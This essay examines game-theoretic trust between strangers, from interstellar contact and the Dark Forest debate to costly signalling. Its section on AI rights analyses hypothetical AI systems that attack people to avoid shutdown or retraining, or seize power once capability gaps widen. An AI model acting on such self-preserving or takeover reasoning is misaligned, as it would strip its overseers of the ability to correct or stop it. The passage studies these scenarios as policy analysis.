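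Some regions may be outside the host's control, for example because they are too far away, but it may still care what happens there. Bostrom describes two ways it could still influence what happens in them. It could predict how distant beings will behave and make its own actions, in places those beings care about, depend on the prediction. If the distant beings understand this, they have a reason to behave as the host would like. The host might also meet them later, when it could respond to what they had done in the meantime.

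A causal decision theorist can accept the possibility of a later meeting as a reason to behave well. But influence through predictions usually requires something like evidential decision theory, because the host may have made its prediction before a civilisation chooses how to act.

If the members of the host agree on enough, their expectations may form cosmic norms. They might agree because advanced societies tend to develop similar values, because they have met and negotiated, or because they can predict each other's choices. Bostrom argues that we would then have prudential and moral reasons to comply. He compares humanity to a guest who follows house rules even when they seem odd. He concludes that any superintelligent AI humans create should be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects these norms and cooperates with others.

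*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks the argument into five assumptions that depend on one another. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense we would recognise, and at least some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale. They must have stable preferences about distant places, those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 17 per cent chance of being true. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that an argument can be unlikely to hold even when each of its assumptions is plausible.

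The essay raises doubts about the coordination step in particular. Radically different minds may use different decision theories and fail to predict each other. If one civilisation is far stronger than the rest, its wishes may be commands rather than norms, and prudence would be the main reason to obey them. The essay also reports early experiments in which language models were asked about these questions. Different families of models settled on different views, and their answers tended to stay centred on humans even when the instructions encouraged a wider perspective. These results are weak evidence about alien minds, since the models learned from human writing, but they give no sign that artificial minds are already converging on a cosmic norm.

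Bostrom accepts that we often don't know what cosmic norms require. He recommends humility and suggests that we may be able to leave many decisions to later, better-informed minds. But a civilisation that has just discovered a neighbour may have to decide how to treat it long before learning what the cosmic host would want.

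## How could cooperative norms be cultivated between minds with no reason to trust each other?

Two minds that share no norm might still build one by acting in ways that reveal what they want. An act can be better evidence than a declaration of peace if it requires a sacrifice that a hostile player would not be willing to make. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out that trustworthy players can use these signals to identify and reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

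### A first step that an attacker would not take

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into an experiment. Two players meet twice, and each knows its own preferences but not the other's. Peaceful players have the preferences of an assurance game, and hostile players have those of a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are in the same proportions as those in the experiment.

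| What happens | Peaceful player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 2 |
| It attacks and the other holds back | 2 | 3 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other attacks | 0 | 0 |

These are the payoffs in the second meeting. In the first, every payoff is multiplied by α, which measures the stakes of that meeting. Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is peaceful. If peaceful players hold back in the first meeting and hostile ones attack, each player knows by the second whether the other is peaceful, and two peaceful players can then safely hold back.

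A hostile player might pretend to be peaceful. Holding back in the first meeting would lower its payoff by α, whatever the other player does. It could then exploit a peaceful partner in the second meeting and get 3 instead of 1. One partner in three is peaceful, so the average gain is 2/3. Pretending therefore leaves the hostile player worse off on average if α is above 2/3.

A peaceful player also takes a risk by holding back in the first meeting. It gains α if the other is peaceful and loses α if the other is hostile, an average loss of α/3. But if it meets another peaceful player, it gets 3 instead of 1 in the second meeting, which is again worth 2/3 on average. It should take the risk as long as α is below 2. The first meeting must therefore matter at least two thirds as much as the second, so that hostile players won't fake restraint, and at most twice as much, so that peaceful players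 are willing to show it.

Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's conclusion, from a 2005 book, that peaceful states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. That is true in this example, but when trust is low, the first stake must be chosen very precisely. If each player sees only a 5 per cent chance that the other is peaceful, α must lie between 0.10 and about 0.11.

The conclusion also depends on how much a hostile player values conquest. If conquest were worth 4 to it instead of 3, no first stake would fully separate the two types when trust was below one in eight. Any stake large enough to stop a hostile player from pretending would also deter a peaceful one. This follows from the condition in Kydd's earlier paper, because the hostile player would now accept as much risk for conquest as the peaceful one would for peace.

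Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play for small sums of money. A computer assigned each player to be peaceful or hostile, and both players knew the odds that the other was peaceful. As the model predicts, reassurance worked best when the stakes of the first meeting were neither very small nor very large. When the first meeting mattered a fifth as much as the second, hostile players made more than 40 per cent of the peaceful gestures. When it mattered twice as much as the second, they made only about 15 per cent, but fewer peaceful players risked making one.

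However, trust was much rarer than the model predicts. Even when there was a two in three chance that the other player was peaceful and the stakes were equal in both meetings, two peaceful players both held back in the second meeting only 54 per cent of the time. When the chance was one in three and the stakes were middling, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

Some players seem to have earned less because they were too pessimistic. In one condition, a peaceful player would have earned an average of 91 cents by holding back first and 65 cents by attacking. Many players still attacked in conditions like this one. Those who attacked also raised their estimate of the other player less after seeing them hold back. Fear of losing may partly explain the attacks, but it doesn't explain the difference in beliefs. A signal that should convince a rational player may therefore fail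 to convince a suspicious one, and a civilisation cannot know in advance how suspicious its neighbour is.

### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of reassurance in 1962, during the Cold War. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side promises anything, and invites the other to reply with a concession of its own choosing. If the other side replies, the next step can be larger. If it exploits the concession, the first side responds firmly but not disproportionately, then tries again. Osgood insisted that no step should weaken a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

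In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the two superpowers and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. In 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops, without asking for anything in return. Kydd's book treats Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals, because a leader planning to expand into Western Europe would not have made them. Both cases fit the theory, although each side had other reasons to want a less expensive rivalry.

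The superpowers had time for several exchanges, could watch each other's forces, and could survive a mistake. Civilisations around different stars might have none of these advantages. If they were 50 light years apart, each step and its reply would take a century, and ten exchanges would take a thousand years. One side might become far stronger in that time, and its early signals would then be poor evidence of how it would use its new weapons.

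Actions are also harder to observe. A step that requires sacrifice could build trust even if the two sides never understood each other's messages, but only if the neighbour sees the step and recognises the sacrifice. A civilisation that dismantled its largest weapon might have no way to show a neighbour 50 light years away that it had done so, or that it had not built another.

The greatest difficulty is that a civilisation may be unable to start with a small risk, because revealing its location could expose it to destruction. Sending a few pictures is much less risky, but a hostile civilisation would gladly send them too. Reassurance through risk or sacrifice is therefore more promising after two civilisations have found each other, or if their defences are good enough to survive a betrayal. Leaving a neighbour alone shows very little about a weak civilisation's intentions, but a strong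 one that could easily destroy its neighbour is giving up something a conqueror would want.

### Expecting the other to choose alike

In 2024, the psychologist Ilan Fischer and colleagues suggested in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* that humanity try to convince extraterrestrials that the two species will make the same choice, rather than try to prove its good intentions. Their theory concerns players who estimate the chance, p, that the other player will choose as they do.

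In a game with the usual payoffs, a player that holds back gets R if the other chooses alike and S if it doesn't. A player that attacks gets P if the other chooses alike and T if it doesn't. Holding back is therefore better when

pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T,

which means that p must be above

(T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

Evidential decision theory treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other player's. Under this theory, a player should cooperate if the probability that both will make the same choice is high enough. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that probability must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In the assurance game with payoffs of 10, 8, 2 and −20, it must exceed 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

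Fischer and colleagues generated 100,000 two-by-two games with random payoffs between 0 and 100 to find out which beliefs would serve humanity best. Both species followed the rule, and each could assume a chance of 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, that the other would make the same choice. Humanity's average payoff was highest when humans assumed a 50 per cent chance that the extraterrestrials would make the same choice, while the extraterrestrials were certain that humans would. In 73 per cent of the games, no other pair of beliefs gave humans a better result.

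Fischer and colleagues conclude that messages to the stars should suggest as much similarity as possible. They advise against describing human goals or intentions, even peaceful ones, or human biology, history, culture or science, because any of these might reveal a difference. The golden records on the Voyager spacecraft do the opposite, carrying information about human nature and achievements. A better message would contain several simple, neutral and unrelated images that express sameness, in case one of them means something unfortunate to the recipients.

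The simulation's best result for people is much worse for the extraterrestrials. In any prisoner's dilemma, the similarity threshold for holding back is above 50 per cent, because T − S is always larger than R − P. People who assume 50 per cent similarity will therefore attack, while extraterrestrials who are certain of similarity will hold back. With the payoffs above, people get 5 and the extraterrestrials get nothing. If both sides had been certain of similarity, each would have got 3.

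The assumption of 50 per cent can even hurt the people who make it. In the assurance game, it leads them to attack a neighbour that was going to hold back, so they get 8 instead of 10 and the neighbour gets −20. The assumption does well on average across random games, but first contact would be a single game, and the random games have no payoff representing extinction. Fischer and colleagues recommend more cautious rules for people in practice, such as choosing the option whose worst result is least bad.

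Recipients would have good reason to doubt a message about similarity, since the sender gains by seeming more similar than it is. Fischer and colleagues warn that extraterrestrials might also send such messages for strategic reasons. By Kydd's test, these messages are weak signals because a hostile civilisation could transmit two identical circles as easily as a peaceful one could. The circles might show that the sender understands sameness, but not that it will hold back when its neighbour does.

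There is also little reason to expect other species to follow the rule. It predicts how people choose in several one-shot games, and experiments show that people like and help those who resemble them, but Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that extraterrestrials may not connect similarity with kindness. A species whose fiercest rivals had always been close relatives might find a similar neighbour more alarming than a dissimilar one.

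### Trade between people and AI systems

Civilisations that have just met must work with whatever trust and institutions they already have. People and artificial minds are in a better position, because people can set up rules before any AI system is strong enough to fight them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using contract law for this purpose. They consider AI systems with their own goals that can plan about as well as people and are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control.

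Under present law, such a system is property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. The system in turn has reason to disable the people who could stop it. Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs, which are the same for both sides. "Attack" includes people shutting down, retraining or totally controlling machines, as well as machines using violence.

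| | The other leaves it alone | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the other alone | 3,000 | 0 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI system with legal penalties would not help, since it already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting AI systems would be a fragile solution. Suppose the law makes people treat an obedient system well enough to give it a payoff of 1,500, which leaves 3,500 for themselves. The system would then rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and people would rather exploit it than leave it alone and get 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 before the law, no division would work, because the system needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. The system might also expect people to repeal a law they found burdensome.

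The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because if one side broke it successfully, no court would be left to punish the breach. But a court could enforce an ordinary sale. For instance, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 from a completed trade and 1 without one. Without courts, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so neither side would risk trading. With courts, if one side breaks the contract, compensation and legal expenses leave each with 2, so both do better by keeping it.

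Each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue while an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because each could quickly upset the balance of power.

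As Salib and Goldstein point out, the reform would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so attacking would still be rational for a side that expected the other to attack. They argue that peace is also risk-dominant because the gains from trade are so large, meaning that trade is the better choice for a side that thinks the other equally likely to attack or trade. With their numbers, this requires more than 2,000 trades. At 1,667 trades, such a side would expect about 2,500 from trading and 3,000 from attacking.

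### How long the gains from trade must last

These totals count a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein mention in a note that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each side discounts by 1 per cent from one trade to the next, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.01 = 300, far less than the 5,000 from attacking. For trade to be worth more than an attack, the discount must be below 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent per trade. If a trade of this size took place every day, a player could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but with one trade a year the limit would be 0.06 per cent a year, and almost no human institution would be patient enough to meet it.

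Doubt about whether trade will continue has the same effect as impatience. If there is a 1 per cent chance after each trade that the other side will have nothing more to offer, the expected total is again about 300. Salib and Goldstein also accept that, as in other repeated games, their peaceful equilibrium holds only if neither side knows which trade will be the last.

The proposal therefore depends on how long people remain useful. Salib and Goldstein address this with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 repairs. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If the system gives the person 5 designs for each repair, both gain. The better the system becomes at designing, the more valuable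 its time is and the more it may be willing to trade for help.

This is a good answer to the claim that people become useless once machines can do everything better. But it fails if keeping people alive uses up something machines need. In the example, the system would rather have the person's food and energy if it could use them to run a copy of itself that made more repairs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this possibility and accept that rights would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity at almost no risk. In an online discussion of AI property rights, one critic compared people in such an economy to a king who produces little but owns a trillion dollars' worth of gold in a country of a billion poor subjects, who might respect his property only until they saw a safe way to take it.

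Rights might also help an AI system become that powerful by letting it buy computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such purchases and require AI systems to disclose how they use their computing power. They also suggest deterring an attack by preparing to destroy resources that AI systems value more than people do, such as advanced chip factories. These measures would need institutions that could detect a breach by an unusually capable offender.

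Evidence from human trade gives the general idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies needed the same food, had roughly similar abilities, and could not copy themselves.

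### Rights as a signal

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People could force a weak system to work entirely for them, so sharing the gains with it would be a costly signal that they intend to cooperate. The strong civilisation that leaves a weak neighbour alone sends a similar signal.

The signal would be less convincing if people could take it back. Salib and Goldstein reassure their human readers that if some AI systems did something terrifying, people would probably unite against them, and the rights would not prevent this. An AI system could read the same passage and conclude that its rights would disappear as soon as people became frightened. A law that people could easily abandon seems unlikely to give machines lasting security.

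Two other papers try to resolve this tension by limiting what each side could lose by trusting the other. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law already balances rights against one another, and could allow people to shut down a dangerous system after fair procedures, which would limit the harm from trusting a bad system. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems an inalienable right to own the code and computers they need to exist, so that a good system would risk less by trusting people and a risky takeover would bring AI systems little extra security.

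Neither proposal would matter much if an AI system still did better by fighting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a simple game in which trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium when confrontation would leave the AI system worse off. If the AI system would gain from confrontation, people expect it and the only equilibrium is conflict. A widening gap in ability, the danger named in the title of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), could make confrontation the better choice for the AI system.

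In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason for powerful AI systems to leave people's property alone even if people are no longer useful to them. If the systems seized everything people owned, each would have to worry about being next, and fewer would work or invest. He compares this to Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of wealth that the other 49 states could take by changing the law. He thinks they leave it alone partly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

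This would protect people only if AI systems saw human property as part of the same system as their own. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses the British settlers in Tasmania, who dispossessed the island's Aboriginal people almost completely in the early nineteenth century but went on respecting property among themselves. AI systems might draw a similar line between themselves and people, especially if they could easily recognise one another and agree on where the line was. This example strengthens the case for granting rights early, because AI systems that had always traded with people under one law would have less reason to think of people as outsiders.

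### A record of living together

Years of peaceful trade might also create trust that no contract could provide. An essay on LessWrong argues that the best evidence of trustworthiness is how long two minds have lived together without destroying each other. A newly met alien civilisation could not build such a record quickly. If either people or machines tried to destroy or enslave the other, the attacker would lose its record and have to start again.

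The essay gives another reason to build the record. Hostile aliens may exist, and people and AI systems might defend themselves better together because their minds work differently. It concludes that cooperation is the dominant strategy even if hostile aliens are unlikely. That goes too far, since an AI system that expected a large immediate gain from attacking people might reasonably ignore a very small chance of needing them later. The essay also accepts that its argument would not influence a system that gave no weight to its own survival.

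Years of peace can be evidence that a partner is peaceful, but the strength of that evidence depends on what a hostile partner would have done. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and a hostile one has a 5 per cent chance of attacking each year. After 50 years without an attack, the chance that the partner is peaceful rises from 50 to about 93 per cent. But if a hostile partner would wait until it was sure of winning, 50 years of peace while it was weak would leave the chance at 50 per cent.

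A record of past behaviour is therefore most informative about whichever side could have attacked safely and didn't. While AI systems remain under human control, their good behaviour is limited evidence of how they would behave with more power, but people's treatment of them reveals something about people. Political scientists have made the related point that states can learn about each other from domestic choices that carry less risk of foreign exploitation. A distant civilisation might likewise judge a species by how it had treated weaker minds within its reach, if the civilisation could observe this and the species had not behaved well only because it knew someone might be watching.

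## How well supported is the assumption that unknown civilisations are hostile?

Nobody has seen how an extraterrestrial civilisation treats weaker minds, so people who expect hostility or friendship have to argue from human history, what it takes to survive for a long time, or the physics of hiding and fighting in space.

### The comparison with Columbus

*Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that a visit from aliens would go much as Columbus's landing in America did, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". The geographer Jared Diamond similarly argued that astronomers who beam signals at the stars are naive, because people have killed, infected, enslaved and displaced unfamiliar people, and have treated chimpanzees and gorillas no better.

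Humans have had radio for only about a century. If civilisations typically keep it for a million years, the chance that another one is as new to it as we are is about 1 in 10,000, so almost any civilisation we met would be far more advanced. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) concludes that humanity would almost certainly lose a fight.

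The comparison with the Spanish conquest is a much poorer guide to what such a civilisation would want, or could do from a distance. The Spanish crossed the Atlantic in weeks, carried diseases to which Americans had no immunity, and found local allies against the Aztecs. A fleet from a star 50 light years away would travel for at least 50 years and wait a century for a reply to any message it sent home. Baum and colleagues mention that such delays might make interstellar war too difficult to coordinate. They also doubt that germs from a separate biosphere could infect people, although any that did would be devastating. The Spanish wanted gold, land and labour, but a civilisation able to travel between stars probably has machines to do its work and raw materials closer to home.

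Hawking's comparison also starts with a visit. People who cross an ocean with soldiers are a biased sample of everyone who might have made contact, and a civilisation that only sends or answers radio signals may have little in common with them. The Billingham report, from NASA-sponsored workshops in 1991 and 1992, noted that many human contacts had benefited both sides and advised caution about historical analogies. Michaud and Cooper (2011), in *SETI*, draw the lesson that civilisations are neither hostile nor peaceful by nature, and act according to circumstances. Chimpanzees and bonobos give equally mixed evidence. Diamond's examples show that a strong society may destroy a weak one, but not how often this happens, even among humans.

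### An estimate from human invasions

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tried to put a number on hostility by asking how likely humans would be to invade another planet. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take each country's share of all invasions between 1915 and 2022, multiply it by the country's share of world military spending, and add up the results. The total is about 5.1 per cent.
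2. Divide by the 195 countries in the world. This gives 0.026 per cent, which Caballero raises to an upper limit of 0.028 per cent.
3. Assume that invasions keep declining by 1.15 per cent a year, as they did over about fifty years, until humanity uses 10¹⁶ watts of power and can travel to nearby stars. At present growth rates this takes about 260 years, and the probability falls to 0.0014 per cent.
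4. Multiply by 15,785, an upper estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The result is 0.22 malicious civilisations.
5. Divide by the galaxy's 40 billion or more potentially habitable planets to find the chance that a message to one of them reaches a malicious civilisation. It is about 1 in 180 billion. (Caballero's printed figure is a hundred times larger, but these inputs give this one.)

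The first step gives the chance that a randomly chosen invasion and a randomly chosen dollar of military spending belong to the same country. This doesn't measure how warlike people are, because the answer would be the same if every country had invaded others ten times as often. The second step is also a poor measure, because adding 195 tiny countries without armies would halve the estimate even though the great powers would be just as dangerous.

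Small changes to the method move the answer a long way:

| Change | Chance that a civilisation is malicious | Malicious civilisations in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014% | 0.22 |
| Invasions stop declining | 0.028% | 4.4 |
| No division by the number of countries | 0.25% | 40 |
| Use the share of countries that have invaded another (51 of 195) | 1.3% | 200 |
| Use that share, and invasions stop declining | 26% | 4,100 |
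| The galaxy has only ten civilisations | 0.0014% | 0.00014 |

The last row is plausible. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) started from deep uncertainty about how many conditions intelligence requires and arrived at only 18 per cent confidence that aliens exist anywhere in the observable universe.

In every row of the table, the chance that a single message reaches a malicious civilisation is at most about 1 in 10 million. The chance is this low mostly because Caballero's inputs put a civilisation on only one habitable planet in 2.5 million, so a message is unlikely to reach anyone. That rarity is no reassurance to a civilisation that has already found a neighbour. In the assurance game used for the Hobbesian trap, the threshold for attacking was about 8 per cent, and the table's middle column has figures both above and below that.

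Caballero also compares the risk from a message with the risk of an impact by an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which happens about once in 100 million years. But the asteroid figure is a risk per year, while the message figure has no time limit, so over a century an impact is a hundred times as likely as the comparison suggests.

### Would only peaceful civilisations survive?

Aggressive civilisations might destroy themselves before they could reach anyone else. The psychologist Albert Harrison argued in 2000 that peaceful societies are more stable than belligerent ones, and Baum and colleagues suggest that a civilisation may have to give up aggression to last. The popular version of this argument is that any surviving aliens must be peaceful, which Gilster and Cooper (2020) call faulty in *SETI and Altruism*.

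A related argument concerns growth. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years, yet there is no sign that anyone has. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially, because they run out of resources and then either collapse or slow down. Their examples include the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who have not expanded in this way, and Easter Island, whose people supposedly exhausted their land. (Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in 2024 that ancient genomes from the island show no sign of a collapse.)

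This theory is about fast growth, and a slow-growing society could still be violent. Two years later, Baum and colleagues connected the theory with peace, reasoning that a civilisation that has learned to live within its means has less need to take what belongs to others. But they described an exception, a "maximally expansive" civilisation that spreads as fast as it sustainably can and consumes whatever it reaches. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that the theory can explain why nobody has colonised the galaxy only if no civilisation ever launches even one successful colony ship, since a colony could outlive the collapse of its home planet.

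Even if aggression usually destroys a civilisation, the survivors may not be safe to meet. Suppose half of all young civilisations are aggressive, and one in ten of these survives long enough to travel between stars, compared with half of the peaceful ones. One in six survivors would then be aggressive, which is twice the proportion at which attack becomes the better choice in the assurance game.

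Ruthlessness may also help a civilisation survive. A single state could end the danger of nuclear war by conquering all the others, and a civilisation with that history might be peaceful at home but still see conquest as the way to deal with rivals. Another civilisation might survive because it avoided every unnecessary fight. Both would be old and stable, so an outsider who knew only their age could not tell them apart.

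Expansion also affects which civilisations a young one is most likely to meet, and these could be quite unlike the typical civilisation. If one surviving civilisation in a hundred settles a thousand star systems and the others keep to one each, about 91 per cent of inhabited systems belong to expanders. The lack of any sign of expanders nearby is some evidence that they are rare or far away.

Even if old civilisations tend to be unselfish, one might still attack humanity. Baum and colleagues imagine a civilisation that values all civilisations equally, sees humans driving other species to extinction, and decides to destroy humanity before it can do the same to other civilisations.

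### Darwin without the evidence

Milligan (2024), in *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens*, objects that the Dark Forest argument applies Darwin's struggle for survival to civilisations without comparable evidence. Darwin could observe living things competing, but nobody has observed competition between civilisations or knows whether natural selection can work on whole civilisations. Milligan adds that real forests are noisy places where species evolve together, and that flowers need birds to pollinate them and parasites need hosts.

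Milligan's objection is strong against the claim that selection must have led every surviving civilisation to hide and kill, since civilisations may meet too rarely for selection to work in this way. But that rarity also weakens his comparison with real forests, because species that have never met cannot have evolved to depend on each other. His objection is also weaker against arguments that start from fear, as in Schelling's story of the burglar, because fear can drive two strangers to attack each other without any history of selection.

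Milligan calls the Dark Forest theory "almost certainly wrong", but his reasons don't support that much confidence. A lack of evidence about how aliens behave is a reason to doubt confident predictions of peace as well as war. Milligan also points out that Liu himself presents the dark forest as the worst possible universe and does not say that we live in it.

Much Soviet writing about space assumed the opposite, that any advanced civilisation would have outgrown conflict and would treat others as comrades. In Murray Leinster's American story *First Contact* (1945), a human ship and an alien one meet far from home, and neither crew dares to part from the other for fear of being followed home. The Soviet novelist Ivan Yefremov wrote *The Heart of the Serpent* (1958) partly as a reply. His characters discuss Leinster's story and reject it because they believe that only a society which has overcome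 war and exploitation could travel between stars. Yefremov had no more evidence about aliens than Leinster did, and both writers projected theories of human society onto them. Yefremov's theory also had to hold for every species with starships, since a single exception would make his characters' trust dangerous.

### How dark is the forest?

The Dark Forest argument depends on civilisations being able to hide. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, replies that space is mostly transparent, so an advanced civilisation could see others by looking. He roughly calculates that seeing details one centimetre across on a planet 10 light years away would take a network of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit, which he thinks nobody will build. But the required width falls in proportion as the details get larger. A network about 30,000 kilometres wide, a little more than twice the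 diameter of Earth, could make out features a kilometre across, and probes could observe the planet from closer range.

Earth is already fairly conspicuous. Its atmosphere has contained a good deal of oxygen, a possible sign of life, for about 2.4 billion years. In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012) calculated how far away a one-square-kilometre receiving array could detect Earth's radio signals. It could pick up a television station's carrier wave from 50 light years. It could detect the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico from as far as 200,000 light years, but only from inside a narrow beam and during the 1 or 2 per cent of the time that the radar was transmitting. That radar operated until the telescope collapsed in 2020. None of Earth's radio signals has yet travelled much more than 100 light years.

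Smith argues that if Liu were right, the strongest civilisations would already have searched every star and destroyed whatever they found, including us. Earth's survival is some evidence against a nearby civilisation that destroys every planet where it detects life, but much weaker evidence against one that waits for signs of technology before attacking.

Smith's other objection is that if everyone hides, it is unclear who would do the killing. This is a difficulty for Liu but does not refute him, because a hunter could hide and still strike from a distant outpost. Smith accepts that it makes sense to hide from a possible exterminator, as earlier science fiction writers had suggested, but he rejects Liu's further claim that it is rational to become one. If telescopes are as good as Smith expects, the advice to hide is also questionable, because a living planet cannot easily conceal its atmosphere.

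### Attack and defence across the stars

Whether a first strike makes sense depends on how likely it is to succeed, which under known physics varies with the target. The most powerful weapon that known physics seems to allow is a beam of light. If a civilisation could focus the entire output of a star like the Sun on Earth, the beam would deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart in about a week, and would kill everything on the surface much sooner. The target would have no warning, because no signal could outrun the beam.

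But as Korhonen pointed out, an attacker's information is old by the time its weapons arrive. For a beam fired from 50 light years away, it is a century old. A planet's orbit is easy to predict over that time, but a space habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second after the attacker saw it could be 3 million kilometres from the expected spot. For an attack between our galaxy and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart, the information would be 5 million years old.

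A fast projectile can steer towards a moving target, but it travels slower than light, so the defenders may see it coming. If they spot the launch, they have d(1/v − 1) years of warning, where d is the distance in light years and v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

| Speed | Warning over 10 light years | Warning over 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 months | 280,000 years |
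| 0.99 | 5 weeks | 25,000 years |
| 0.999 | 4 days | 2,500 years |

Defenders with enough warning could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. If it is a light year away and travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light, a sideways push of one metre per second will make it miss by about 35,000 kilometres, unless it can correct its course. The push takes far less energy than the launch did. An invading fleet would be worse off than a projectile, since it would have to carry fuel for slowing down, and its engines would probably reveal it as it braked.

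Over intergalactic distances, these facts suggest that a prepared defender with its people and industry spread over many moving habitats would have the advantage, and that a war of conquest would use up more resources than it could gain. But an attacker with a lead of a billion years might overwhelm any defence by sheer numbers, hide its projectiles, or use physics unknown on Earth. Warning time also shrinks quickly as an attacker's speed rises. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel so fast that signals from it would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. The paper discusses how those on board could protect themselves by taking an unpredictable path, but a weapon at that speed would be almost impossible to stop.

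Defence has the smallest advantage between neighbouring stars, where first contact is most likely, and hardly any for a species that lives on one planet. Two old, dispersed civilisations would have little to gain by striking first, because their strikes would usually fail. In the formal models of first strikes, that makes restraint the safer choice. Humanity lives on one planet, so an attacker could count on hitting it. The physics therefore suggests that mature civilisations could coexist peacefully, but it gives young ones little protection.

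### Should anyone send a message?

Humans have been sending messages into space since a transmission to Venus in 1962. *The Search for Technosignatures* reports that no policy guides or limits the practice. The International Academy of Astronautics approved the best-known set of principles in 1989. Under these principles, people should not answer a signal without international consultation, but the principles are not binding and do not cover messages sent before anyone has detected a signal.

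Supporters of transmitting include the Russian radio astronomer Aleksandr Zaitsev, who wanted to tell other civilisations "You are not alone!" (*Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*). He also pointed out that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, agree with Hawking that transmitting may be unwise, and call for a moratorium until there is international consensus.

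Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, replies that messages do not uniquely increase the risk, even from hostile super-civilisations. Calculations by Haqq-Misra and colleagues support this for past messages. An array that could detect Arecibo's radar across the galaxy could detect the Lone Signal project's messages from only 1.5 light years away, closer than the nearest star. That support would not extend to a powerful transmitter that ran for centuries.

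Cortellesi also recognises that a few people's messages could affect everyone. This gives the most optimistic group too much influence. If fifty groups could each afford a strong transmitter, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to transmit, the chance that at least one would transmit would be 92 per cent.

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending a message as

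U = p⟨M⟩ − C,

where p is the chance that someone detects it, ⟨M⟩ is the average value of the response, and C is what it costs to send. The dispute is about whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative. Haqq-Misra claims to prove that this question is undecidable, by connecting it with Alan Turing's result that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

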